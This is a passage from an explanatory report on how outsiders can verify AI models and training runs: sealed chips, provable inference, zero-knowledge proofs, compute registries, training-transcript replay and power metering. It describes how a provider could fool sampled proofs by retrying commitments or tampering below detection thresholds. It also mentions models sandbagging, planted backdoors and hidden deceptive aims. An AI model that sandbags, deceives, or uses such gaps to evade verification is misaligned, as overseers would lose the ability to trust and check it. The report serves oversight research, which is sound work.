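In a larger trial, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain looked inside GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, while running it in sealed environments on eight Nvidia H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), who work for Tinfoil, the company that sells the platform, report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that sealing the chips added 6.7 percent to the running time in ordinary use and 33.4 percent with a tool that records the model's activations. Sealing adds more time with the tool because the tool makes the ordinary processor send the AI chip many more instructions, and a sealed system has to encrypt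 each one. These percentages leave out the slowdown from the tool itself. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds normally and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the sealing, nearly five times as long.

GLM-5.1 fits on one group of eight chips, but the largest models do not. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current sealed systems as generally unsuitable for running the most powerful models at large scale, because their weights take up several terabytes. Such a model has to run on many machines, which must attest to one another and encrypt everything they exchange. The 2024 trial's report warns that the timing of messages between chips could reveal secrets about the model, even if nobody can read the messages. Trask and colleagues name large sealed clusters as their next goal. For smaller models, they think the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code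 review.

### Anthropic's provable inference

Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference. *AViD Workshop 2026* quotes the company's definition of this as a technique for "signing" a model's outputs so that they can be attributed to a specific set of weights. A customer could use the signature to check whether an answer came from the same model that evaluators tested.

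Anthropic publishes goals for its safety work in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says that the goals may change, that it will report whether it achieves them, and that it has removed some sensitive details from the public version. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the wider policy that includes the roadmap as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

Anthropic has since reported that it built the prototype it promised. According to the company, the prototype runs on the systems that serve customers and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights.

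For customers to check for themselves that an answer came from the tested model, Anthropic would have to publish a cryptographic commitment to the weights that evaluators tested and give customers a way to verify signatures. It would also have to keep the signing key somewhere its own staff could not use it freely, such as inside a sealed chip. Otherwise, it could sign the output of any model. If the signature covered only the weights, Anthropic could still change the system prompt, the tools and the reasoning budget.

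Developers have a reason to build such systems even if no regulator asks for them. An employee or intruder who secretly replaced a model's weights could give millions of users a sabotaged model, and a signature check could alert the developer to the switch.

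## Zero-knowledge proofs about AI models

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a secret model produced a particular answer, and anyone with an ordinary computer could check the proof. Outsiders would not have to trust the chip maker, as they do with sealed hardware, and nobody outside the company would have to see the weights, as recomputation requires.

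### What makes a proof zero-knowledge

Suppose Maya says she can tell two brands of cola apart by taste, and Tom, who can't, wants proof. He pours a glass of each and lets her taste both. Then, behind a screen, he tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the glasses. Maya tastes them again and says whether he swapped them. They do this 20 times.

The test is complete, meaning Maya will pass if her claim is true. It is sound, meaning she will almost certainly fail if the claim is false, since the chance of guessing right 20 times is about one in a million. It is also zero-knowledge, meaning someone without the secret could produce a record that looks just like a real one. Tom could have written such a record without Maya because he already knew the right answer each time.

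The definition also has to cover verifiers who break the rules. If Tom secretly filled one glass with a third brand, he would learn from Maya's answer whether she can recognise that brand too.

A developer can't play this game with every customer. Instead, it commits to all its calculations, and a hash of the commitment determines which questions it has to answer. Changing any calculation changes the questions, so the developer can't choose convenient ones in advance. But it can discard a commitment that leads to questions it can't answer and try another, so these proofs need a much smaller chance of error than one in a million.

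### Checking a warhead without measuring it

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) applies zero-knowledge proofs to a physical object. Inspectors who watch a country dismantle its warheads want to know that each one is genuine, but the design is secret. The paper proposes comparing each warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, such as one that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile.

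A machine fires neutrons at the warhead, and a panel of detectors behind it counts how many get through at each point. These counts would reveal the warhead's design, so the host country secretly loads each detector beforehand with enough counts to bring the total to a fixed number. If a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point and 900 at another, the host preloads 700 and 100, and the inspectors see 1,000 at both. A decoy that let 500 through at the first point would produce a total of 1,200 there.

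The host might try to preload a panel to suit a decoy. To prevent this, the inspectors decide at random which panel goes behind the reference and which behind the warhead under inspection. If the host has made a different panel for each, it has an even chance of going undetected once, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of going undetected ten times. Neutron counts vary randomly, but if the preloaded counts vary in the same way, the totals follow the same distribution for every design, so the noise reveals nothing about the design.

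The method shows only that two objects match, so if the reference is a decoy, matching decoys will also pass. It protects the secret only if the host is honest and careful, because a wrongly loaded panel produces a picture of the difference.

### Turning an answer into equations

To prove something about a model's answer, the developer first has to express the calculation as equations. Suppose one unit in the network receives the numbers 3 and 5 and has weights of 2 and −1. Its output is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 5 = 1. The developer commits to all five numbers and proves that they satisfy

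*y* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>

A full run of the model is a very long list of such equations, in which the output of one step is an input to the next. The prompt and the answer are public, while the weights and everything in between can stay secret. Some steps, such as rounding, are awkward to write as sums and products, so the developer instead proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) counts about 600 billion committed numbers and 700 billion table lookups for one text of 16,384 tokens run through Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights.

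Randomness lets a verifier check many equations at once. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. To multiply two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 in the ordinary way, a computer needs a billion multiplications. To check the claim that *Y* = *WX*, a verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

*Yr* = *W*(*Xr*)

This takes three million multiplications, and if *Y* is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample* that someone who runs this check directly needs to see the matrices. Zero-knowledge systems run related checks on committed numbers without revealing them.

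The arithmetic also has to be exact. Proof systems count the way a clock does, returning to zero after a certain number. On a 12-hour clock, 5 + 9 = 2, so a cheat could pass off 14 as 2. In Solberg's system, the count returns to zero after about 2.1 billion. Some sums inside a language model can exceed a billion, so the proof has to include limits on the size of the numbers.

### Why these proofs were so slow

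Anchuri and colleagues estimate that a proof usually takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as the original calculation, because the prover has to do a lot of cryptographic work for every elementary step. The numbers also take up more space. In the system Lim and Yong used, the cryptography requires 32 bytes for each weight, so a model with 70 billion weights would take up 2.24 terabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes at the common 16 bits per weight.

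*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2024 a system called ZKML took 3,652 seconds to prove a run of a GPT-2 version with only 81 million weights. By 2025 zkGPT had cut the time for GPT-2 to 21.8 seconds. The first big increase in model size came with zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), which proved a run of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights in 803 seconds on one AI chip, while keeping the weights secret. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) still called such proofs infeasible for large models.

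### Proofs for a model with 400 billion weights

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

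The table compares FlashProve with zkLLM and with three other systems from 2026. Lim and Yong call theirs Sampled Layerwise Proofs.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Zero-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | A whole run | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Llama 2, 70 billion | 5 of the 163 pieces of a run | 1,259 seconds | No |
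| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | By default, one token after 1,024 others | 59 seconds alone, or about 9 each in batches of 24 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | A whole text of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 153 random samples from a run | 450 seconds | Designed to be, but the argument is incomplete |

The figure of 59 seconds comes from *Maverick* (2026), which describes a kind of check that takes less computation. The client stores 3.3 gigabytes of data about the model, and the server does no computation beyond producing the answer.

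Proving is now tens of times slower than running the model, down from thousands. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times the prefill time, the time the model takes to read a text in one pass. Sable's proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own software takes to process the same tokens. The baselines differ, so these figures do not show which system is faster.

A busy service could not practically prove every answer at 72 times the computing needed to produce it, but it could prove its answers on a safety test. Proving 300 test answers would take about as much computing as producing 21,600 ordinary ones. The service could also prove a random one percent of its answers, which would add about 72 percent to the computing it uses. It would have to commit to each answer before learning whether that answer had to be proved.

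Text length is a bigger obstacle for safety tests. FlashProve's results are for texts of 1,024 tokens and Sable's go up to 16,384, while an AI agent in a serious test may process millions of tokens.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals some combinations of the numbers inside the model, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights. Sable is therefore suitable for open-weight models or for an auditor who is allowed to see the weights.

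### What a FlashProve proof leaves open

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that zero-knowledge proofs could help verify compliance with agreements to pace AI development. They would also let customers check whether a routing service had secretly switched to a cheaper model, although each proof covers less than a customer might assume.

By default, FlashProve proves that one token is the model's top choice after the preceding text. Solberg notes that an optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. It does not check the random choice of words that most chatbots use, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as complete. Song adds that FlashProve does not deal with hidden system prompts or hidden reasoning, and that the model's architecture (such as its number of layers) must be public.

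FlashProve's developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that their protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. According to Pogorelec, they do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the software people run all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

A proof is also only as strong as its cryptography. Lim and Yong's prototype used test parameters, and whoever generates such parameters may learn a secret that lets them forge proofs. A real service would need parameters from a trustworthy procedure. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found affect any of these systems.

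### Proving one version and serving another

Because rounding varies between machines, most proof systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so that every step has one right answer. This version does not behave exactly like the original. FlashProve's top token choice differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. The figure is about 14 percent for Sable and about 15 percent for Lim and Yong's system.

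If evaluators tested the original model but the developer's proofs cover answers from the whole-number version, the proofs are about a model that nobody tested. The developer could avoid this by having evaluators test the whole-number version and serving it to customers. Solberg's software runs that version as fast as one in a common 8-bit format when handling one request at a time, and at 79 percent of the 8-bit version's speed when handling 32 at a time.

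If a developer keeps serving the original, the two versions will sometimes give different answers, and even an honest developer will then have no valid proof to offer. Song points out that these failures depend on the model's hidden numbers, so anyone who records which answers lack proofs gradually learns about the model. A badly loaded detector panel causes the same kind of leak in the warhead scheme.

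FlashProve-Next, which Song wrote as an independent researcher, avoids the whole-number version. The provider runs its model as usual and records the numbers that pass between steps. The proof then checks individual steps, allowing for the rounding that one step can cause. Each check starts from the recorded inputs, so rounding errors do not build up. In tests on five models, Song found no false alarms in about 1.85 million blocks of calculation.

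### How 105 samples can be enough

FlashProve-Next saves work by checking only a random sample of the steps. If a fraction *σ* of the computation is bad, *k* random samples all miss it with probability (1 − *σ*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If half the computation is bad, 105 samples all miss it with probability 2<sup>−105</sup>.

That looks like far more certainty than anyone needs, but the provider can keep trying. It can change a random number in its commitment, see which samples the new hash selects, and repeat until all the samples happen to be good. Song allows for *Q* = 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, about 18 billion billion. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is at most

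*Q*(1 − *σ*)<sup>*k*</sup> = 2<sup>64</sup> × 2<sup>−105</sup> = 2<sup>−41</sup>

or about 1 in 2.2 trillion. Smaller amounts of bad computation take more samples to catch with the same certainty. The proof draws from three separate pools, so the total is three times the number for each pool.

| Share of bad computation to catch | Samples per pool | Total | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
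| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

If an outsider supplies the random numbers after the provider has committed, the provider can't retry as freely and the proof needs fewer samples. The 450-second run on Qwen3 used this version, with 51 samples per pool. Song allows for 2<sup>30</sup> attempts by the provider, which leaves a chance of about 1 in 2 million that one succeeds.

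### What falls below the threshold

At the default setting, the guarantee covers only answers in which at least half the computation, or at least half the word choices, are bad. Song says a provider could skip just under half the work, or replace just under half the words, in every answer without contradicting the guarantee. In practice, the samples would catch much of this, but they would catch much less when the fraud is small. If one percent of the steps in a pool are bad, all 105 samples miss them 35 percent of the time, so a provider who can retry would need about three attempts on average to pass.

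Song chose the threshold to catch providers who want to save money. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes almost every step of the calculation wrong, so a threshold of half is enough. The threshold is poorly suited to catching sabotage. Someone who wants a model to give bad advice can run the full calculation honestly and then change ten words out of a thousand, and Song explicitly excludes such tampering from the guarantee. Song also excludes some elaborate tricks designed to fool the proof system, and estimates that one could skip about 70 percent of the work of reading a prompt while only about 4 percent of the computation counted as bad.

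A small sample can easily miss a fault. In Lim and Yong's 70-billion-weight run, the system always checks the two pieces next to the prompt and the answer, plus three of the other 161 chosen at random. If one of those 161 is false, the chance of checking it is 3/161, or 1.9 percent. Finding the same fault with 95 percent probability would take 160 independent audits. A provider that chose its own random numbers could also retry quickly until the sample missed the false piece, since one attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. Lim and Yong therefore want an outside party to supply the random numbers after the provider has committed.

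### When the check depends on a person

All these proofs concern calculations that a computer can do alone. But some checks depend on an outside source, such as a physician who judges an employee's medical records or a laboratory that tests a new drug. In October 2026, Alessandro Chiesa (who also worked on FlashProve), Ziyi Guan and Burcu Yıldız proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that such checks cannot in general be zero-knowledge. This holds even if the verifier spends much longer on the check than the original work took.

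The argument uses an enormous table of random zeros and ones. An outside source will reveal any entry to anyone who names its row. The prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros, and the name of that row is the secret.

A cheating prover who knows of no such row can pick a row at random and run the honest prover's software, feeding it false answers so that the row appears to be all zeros. The software then sends exactly the messages it would send if the row really were all zeros, so the verifier can't use them to tell a cheating prover from an honest one. The verifier can only find out by asking the outside source about that row, which requires knowing which row it is. Any method that reliably catches the cheating prover must therefore sometimes reveal an honest prover's secret.

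Similarly, in the drug example, a company that wants to buy a new drug could have a laboratory test it, but the laboratory needs a sample, and anyone with a sample can work out the drug's secret structure.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every check of this kind, but particular checks may still be possible. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, does not avoid this limit. If both systems know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it, and if only the honest one knows it, the theorem still applies.

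If an outside source, such as the physician, digitally signs each question and answer, the prover can show in zero knowledge that it holds genuine signed answers that support its conclusion, and the verifier never has to contact the source. However, the source sees the secret questions, and everyone has to trust it to sign only genuine answers and to keep its signing key safe.

### Safety tests graded by people

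Many tests of dangerous abilities depend on human judgement. Suppose a developer wants to prove that biologists read its model's answers to 300 questions about pathogens and found none of them useful to an attacker, but the questions and answers are too dangerous to publish. No equation can determine whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, so a proof about the model's calculations can't show that the answers are useless to an attacker.

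Each biologist would sign the question, the answer and the grade together. The developer would then prove, without showing the text, that the committed model produced each answer, that every grade has a valid signature, and that no grade is "useful". The public would learn only that the model passed.

The developer could still mislead people by choosing which grades to include. It could collect grades for 1,000 answers and prove something about only the best 300, or ask several biologists and keep the most favourable grade. To prevent this, the evaluator should commit to the list of questions and graders before the test, and the proof should cover the whole list. The biologists could also be wrong, as the specialists who first graded GPT-6 Astra's physics answers were. Their signatures would not reveal such mistakes, because a signature only shows that an expert gave the grade.

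Tests that software can grade are easier. The grading program is a calculation, so the developer can include it in the proof. This also works if the grader is an AI model with committed weights, although the developer then has to produce proofs about two models.

### A correct run and a safe model

A complete proof of inference shows that the prover has a calculation that leads from a given prompt to a given answer using the committed weights. Song notes that it does not show which machine did the work, and that a proof produced afterwards would look the same. It also does not show that the committed weights are what the developer advertises. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which many of the weights in a nominally large model do nothing. Only testing the committed model can show what it can do.

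A proof of inference covers one prompt, but safety claims usually concern every prompt that users might send. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, illustrate the difference with a model that should never reveal a secret. If someone finds a prompt that makes the model reveal it, anyone can check this by running the model once. Verifying that no prompt up to a certain length will do so is co-NP-complete in general, and most computer scientists believe that claims of this type do not always have short, easily checked proofs. Feng and Stiller found efficient methods for some very restricted models, but the problem becomes hard again with as few as two layers that can combine information from the whole text.

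They also measured how often a limited search would miss a leak. After planting secrets in models, they tried all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set and found 30 cases in which at least one prompt revealed the secret. A tester who tried only 256 of those prompts, chosen at random, would on average have missed the leak in 41 percent of those cases. Cryptographic proofs that all 256 runs were correct would not have revealed the missed leaks.

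Such a proof does not detect sandbagging either. If a model deliberately gives a wrong answer to a question about nerve agents, the developer can still prove that the answer was correctly computed from the model's weights.

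## Verifying training runs and computing power from outside

A developer could prove that every answer its customers receive comes from a tested model and still be secretly training a more dangerous one. To rule this out, a verifier needs evidence about the developer's computers. Many proposals for AI rules therefore start with computing power, which an outsider can estimate without inspecting any model.

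### Why verifiers count chips

Large data centres are hard to hide, and their specialised chips come from very few factories. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, estimated that fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make suitable chips. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it from owner to owner. Electricity is also easy to measure, but Baker and colleagues prefer to account for AI chips because electricity has many more uses.

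Chips look the same whether they are training a model to find new medicines or to write malicious software. A rule based on compute therefore assumes that the size of a training run is a fair guide to what the model can do. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the example of a US executive order that temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

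### How well compute predicts ability

The assumption is reasonable for models built with similar methods at about the same time. More compute makes such models better on average, although Shavit notes that researchers could not reliably predict which abilities a larger run would produce.

The assumption stops holding over several years, because developers learn to get the same performance for less. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. That estimate covers the cost of running models, so it does not directly measure how fast the compute needed for training has fallen.

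A fixed limit on training compute misses more dangerous models each year. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a treaty sets its limit there. If the compute needed for that ability falls threefold a year, about 10<sup>25</sup> operations will be enough after two years, and the treaty will not cover such a run. If it falls 13-fold a year, 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations will be enough by then, only about twice what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The limit will also catch more harmless models each year, because better chips will let more developers cross it.

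A limit on training also doesn't cover what people do with a model afterwards. A model can solve harder problems with the same weights if it writes out more reasoning before it answers, and Epoch AI's re-tests showed that better software and a larger text allowance can raise a model's score. A developer that stays under a training limit can therefore make up part of the lost capability by using more computing power for each answer.

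One remedy is to raise the compute limit as chips improve. Baker and colleagues do this by defining computing as "large-scale" if it would take thousands of high-end chips several months. Shavit argues that the training runs of greatest concern may be those near the frontier, which are also the easiest to detect. This is probably the best argument for rules on compute. A rising limit gives governments warning when new abilities first appear, but it does not stop those abilities from spreading to smaller models later.

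### How inspectors could find an undeclared run

Shavit proposes a system with three parts. At random moments, software built into each chip hashes the piece of the model in the chip's memory and stores the hash where the owner cannot change it. The developer keeps a record of every training run. An international body keeps a register of who owns which chips.

Inspectors then pick chips from the register at random, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer has to produce a training record that explains it.

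The number of inspections needed depends on what share of an owner's chips a forbidden run would use. If it used 2 percent of them, 114 random inspections would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one chip from the run. Shavit assumes that each chip stores a hash every ten days on average, so 5 percent of the chips would store none in a given month, and inspectors would need to check about 120 chips instead.

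The table gives Shavit's estimates of the inspections needed for a 90 percent chance of catching a violation within 30 days of its end. The estimates assume Nvidia H100 chips and a training run at least twice the limit.

| Limit on a training run, in operations | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
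| 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> (Google's PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 60 | 6,020 |

Lowering the limit tenfold requires roughly ten times as many inspections. If a treaty lowered its limit each year to keep covering systems with the same abilities, it would soon need a very large inspectorate. Covering only the largest runs would take a manageable number of inspectors. Shavit estimated that about 232 could cover 10 million faster chips worldwide at a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, compared with the 280 inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

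The system would cover only chips with the necessary security features. By 2023 companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked these features. The logging software would also have to recognise other work that some AI chips do, such as climate modelling. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this kind of logging is one to five years away.

### Re-running part of a training run

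A training transcript is the record used to explain a hash. It contains the settings of the run, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so the verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the verifier trains from the earlier checkpoint on the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the later one. Scher and Thiergart say that this method can verify practically every property of a run, including the model's design and its data.

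Random checks are good at catching large deviations but often miss small ones. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuning run of 200 steps in which the auditor checks 10. The chance of picking a false step is 5 percent if there is one, 23 percent if there are five and 41 percent if there are ten. The paper's system is more likely to check steps where the reported error or the weights changed unusually. In two tests, it reduced audit time by 49 and 67 percent. In another, the false steps did not look unusual, and the audit took 38 percent longer than random checking. The researchers also decided how many steps to check knowing which ones were false, information a real auditor would not have.

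A test that takes less compute can cover every part of the run. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) found that a language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. A verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data that supposedly came just before it. These checks added as little as 1.3 percent to the compute of the original run. Choi and colleagues also have the developer fix the random starting weights and the order of the data in advance, which makes it harder to invent a training transcript afterwards. They say their methods are not provably robust and will almost certainly miss a false transcript that differs from the true one in only a few pieces of data.

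A few pieces of data can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Rounding makes checking harder, as it does when a verifier re-runs a model's answers, because the verifier has to accept checkpoints that match only approximately. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, removed this uncertainty by making every machine do the arithmetic in the same order. Anyone can repeat any of the 80,957 training steps of their 1.6-billion-weight model on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same numbers as the original 48 chips. Enough volunteers can check every step between them. If only one step were false, a random check of 1,000 steps would have about a 1.2 percent chance of including it.

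This precision made training about five times slower than with optimised ordinary software. As a result, Donaghy and colleagues used a tenth as much text as the makers of a comparable open model, and Open-1B does worse on benchmarks. They also had to publish all the training data and the checkpoints, which a developer of a secret model would not do.

For secret models, Shavit suggests a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have vetted, with no outside connection. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. Later it loads the transcript into the cluster, where software checks it against the hashes, repeats the chosen parts of the run and reports whether the results match. The verifier never sees the data or the weights, but both sides have to agree on who builds and guards the cluster.

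Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to verify training without a cluster. A program on the developer's own machines takes a fingerprint of the weights after each update, adds it to a signed record and occasionally replays a step. Training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 19% longer with this method. The practical version only works if the developer cannot forge or alter the program. This is a strong assumption when the developer controls the computer it runs on, especially if the developer is a state.

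### Cryptographic proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show that a declared procedure produced a committed set of weights, without revealing the weights or the data. Proving a training run takes much more computation than proving a single answer, because the proof has to cover every update. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that took 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with about 10 million weights. At that speed, proving as many steps as Open-1B's training took would require more than two years, even though the image model has less than a hundredth as many weights as Open-1B.

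In zkLLMPoT (zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models), the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the developer cannot train the model on them first. Despite its name, zkLLMPoT does not prove how the model was trained.

Liang and colleagues estimate proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on texts of 512 tokens. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. They got these figures by adding up separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic inputs, so the time for one complete proof of a real model could differ. Such a proof could support a claim about a model's test score, but not a claim that the developer stayed under a compute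 limit or left out certain data.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, aim to prove the training steps themselves, but only for fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. They report that proving each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, so a 200-step run would take about one to two hours to prove. Nobody has done this at close to the scale of training a leading model from scratch.

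### Proving what a memory holds

The hashes in Shavit's system are evidence of what a chip's memory held at a random moment. A verifier may instead want to confirm that a chip's memory holds no model, for example because two states have agreed to leave some of their chips idle.

A verifier can check that a server isn't holding a hidden model by filling its memory with random numbers. Random numbers can't be compressed, so a machine that stores them all has little room for anything else. Suppose a server's chips have 640 gigabytes of memory and the verifier sends 630 gigabytes of random numbers. If the owner kept a 140-gigabyte model in memory, at least 130 gigabytes of the random numbers would be missing. The verifier then asks for 20 small blocks chosen at random, and the chance that the server still has all 20 is about 1 percent. The owner must answer before there is time to fetch missing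 blocks from another machine.

Filling the memory also overwrites whatever was there, so the same procedure can prove erasure. It protects secrets unusually well because it reveals nothing about the erased model. But it covers only one memory at one time, and the owner may have another copy of the weights elsewhere. It is therefore less suited to confirming that a model no longer exists than to confirming that chips are idle, since they cannot do any other large job while the memory is full.

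### What a power meter can rule out

A transcript covers the work a developer declares, but the same chips may have done other work. Every operation uses energy, so a verifier can look for undeclared work by putting a trusted meter on the power supply, without relying on the chips' own reports. However, the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the same energy total can correspond to very different amounts of computing.

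Kimpson and colleagues derive a limit on the undeclared computing that a power reading cannot exclude:

*β* = the smaller of *h*(*r*<sub>hi</sub> − *r*<sub>lo</sub>)/*r*<sub>cov</sub> + Δ*E*/(*r*<sub>cov</sub>*C*) and (1 − *h*)*γ*

The table defines each symbol. The values are for an Nvidia A100 chip over one second, with declared work using half its capacity. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

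| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *β* | Most undeclared computing that the reading cannot exclude, as a share of *C* | To be calculated |
| *C* | Most operations the chip could do in the period, in the declared number format | 312 trillion |
| *h* | Share of *C* that the declared work takes up | 0.5 |
| *r*<sub>hi</sub>, *r*<sub>lo</sub> | Highest and lowest plausible energy for one declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
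| *r*<sub>cov</sub> | Lowest plausible energy for one undeclared operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| Δ*E* | Uncertainty about the energy used for everything except computing | 41.2 joules |
| *γ* | Chip's top speed in the undeclared work's number format, divided by its top speed in the declared format | 2 |

The first expression is the limit set by energy, which comes to 1.33. Uncertainty about the declared work contributes 0.5 × 1.09/0.51, or 1.07, and uncertainty about other uses of energy contributes 41.2/159, or 0.26. The second expression is the limit set by the chip's capacity, which is (1 − 0.5) × 2, or 1. *β* is the smaller of the two limits, so it is 1.

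In this example, the meter adds nothing to what the verifier could conclude from the chip's published speed, which is that the undeclared half of the chip's capacity may have been in use the whole time. *β* is 1 instead of 0.5 because the chip works twice as fast in the other number format.

The worst case is *β* = 1.16, when declared work takes up 42 percent of capacity. It is deliberately cautious because it assumes that every uncertainty favours a cheat at once, which may be physically impossible. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested actual schedules, including one in which the chip did undeclared work equal to 41 percent of its capacity while using no more energy than an honest run could have. The true worst-case *β* for a verifier with only a meter and confirmation of the number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

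More information brings the limit down. Each row of this table adds to the ones above it.

| What the verifier adds | Worst-case *β* | What this reveals or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of the declared work's number format | 1.16 | Reveals a detail of the training method |
| Re-running the declared work, with the chip's clock speed and memory use known | 0.34 | Exposes code, data and weights, unless a trusted cluster protects them |
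| A restriction to undeclared work that uses at least as much energy as measured parts of a real language model | 0.071 | Reveals nothing, but may be false |
| Ruling out that the chip was cold and idle | 0.059 | Reveals something about how the owner uses the chip |

With all four, *β* in the half-declared example falls from 1 to about 0.05. But the second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for establishing it is ready to use. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the worst case at about 1. An antenna beside the machine might one day pick up the clock speed from outside.

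If the 0.059 figure held across 100,000 chips, the undeclared work could equal that of 5,900 chips, and Baker and colleagues call computing with thousands of chips large-scale. Kimpson and colleagues give no figure for a whole data centre. They measured single chips of one model, used the chips' own energy counters instead of an outside meter, and could not control the clock speed. Their formula also assumes that the declared work took place, which a verifier would have to confirm with a transcript or a proof.

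The formula uses only the total energy over a period, so the verifier could receive one number a month. That would reveal far less about a developer's experiments than a second-by-second record, although such a record might help distinguish training from other work.

### From compute to abilities and aims

Checks on compute have one advantage over tests of a model's abilities, because a model cannot distort them by deliberately underperforming. If a verifier could establish that a country's chips did no more than a certain amount of computing, that would be good evidence that the country had not trained a model as large as the leading ones. It would be weaker evidence that the country had no model with a particular ability, because someone there might have found a more efficient training method or obtained the weights of a model trained elsewhere.

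A verified transcript supports more specific claims. The verifier can search the training data for, say, code that exploits security flaws, and can test the final checkpoint knowing which run produced it. Such tests still face the usual difficulties of proving that a model cannot do something.

Auditors can learn almost nothing about a model's aims from the amount of compute used to train it, since an honest model and a deceptive one could take the same number of operations. Checking every training step, as Open-1B allows, could rule out that someone planted an aim with undeclared data. It would not detect an aim that emerged from the declared data by itself, because every step would still replay correctly. A verified transcript could still help auditors look for such an aim by assuring them that they were searching the data the developer had used. In the experiment where four teams searched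 for a planted aim, the three that succeeded had the training data.

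## How ready these methods are, and what can stand in for them

No working system for checking a rival's training runs is available to governments today. Several research teams have estimated how long it would take to build one and suggested what governments could use in the meantime.

### What the time estimates assume

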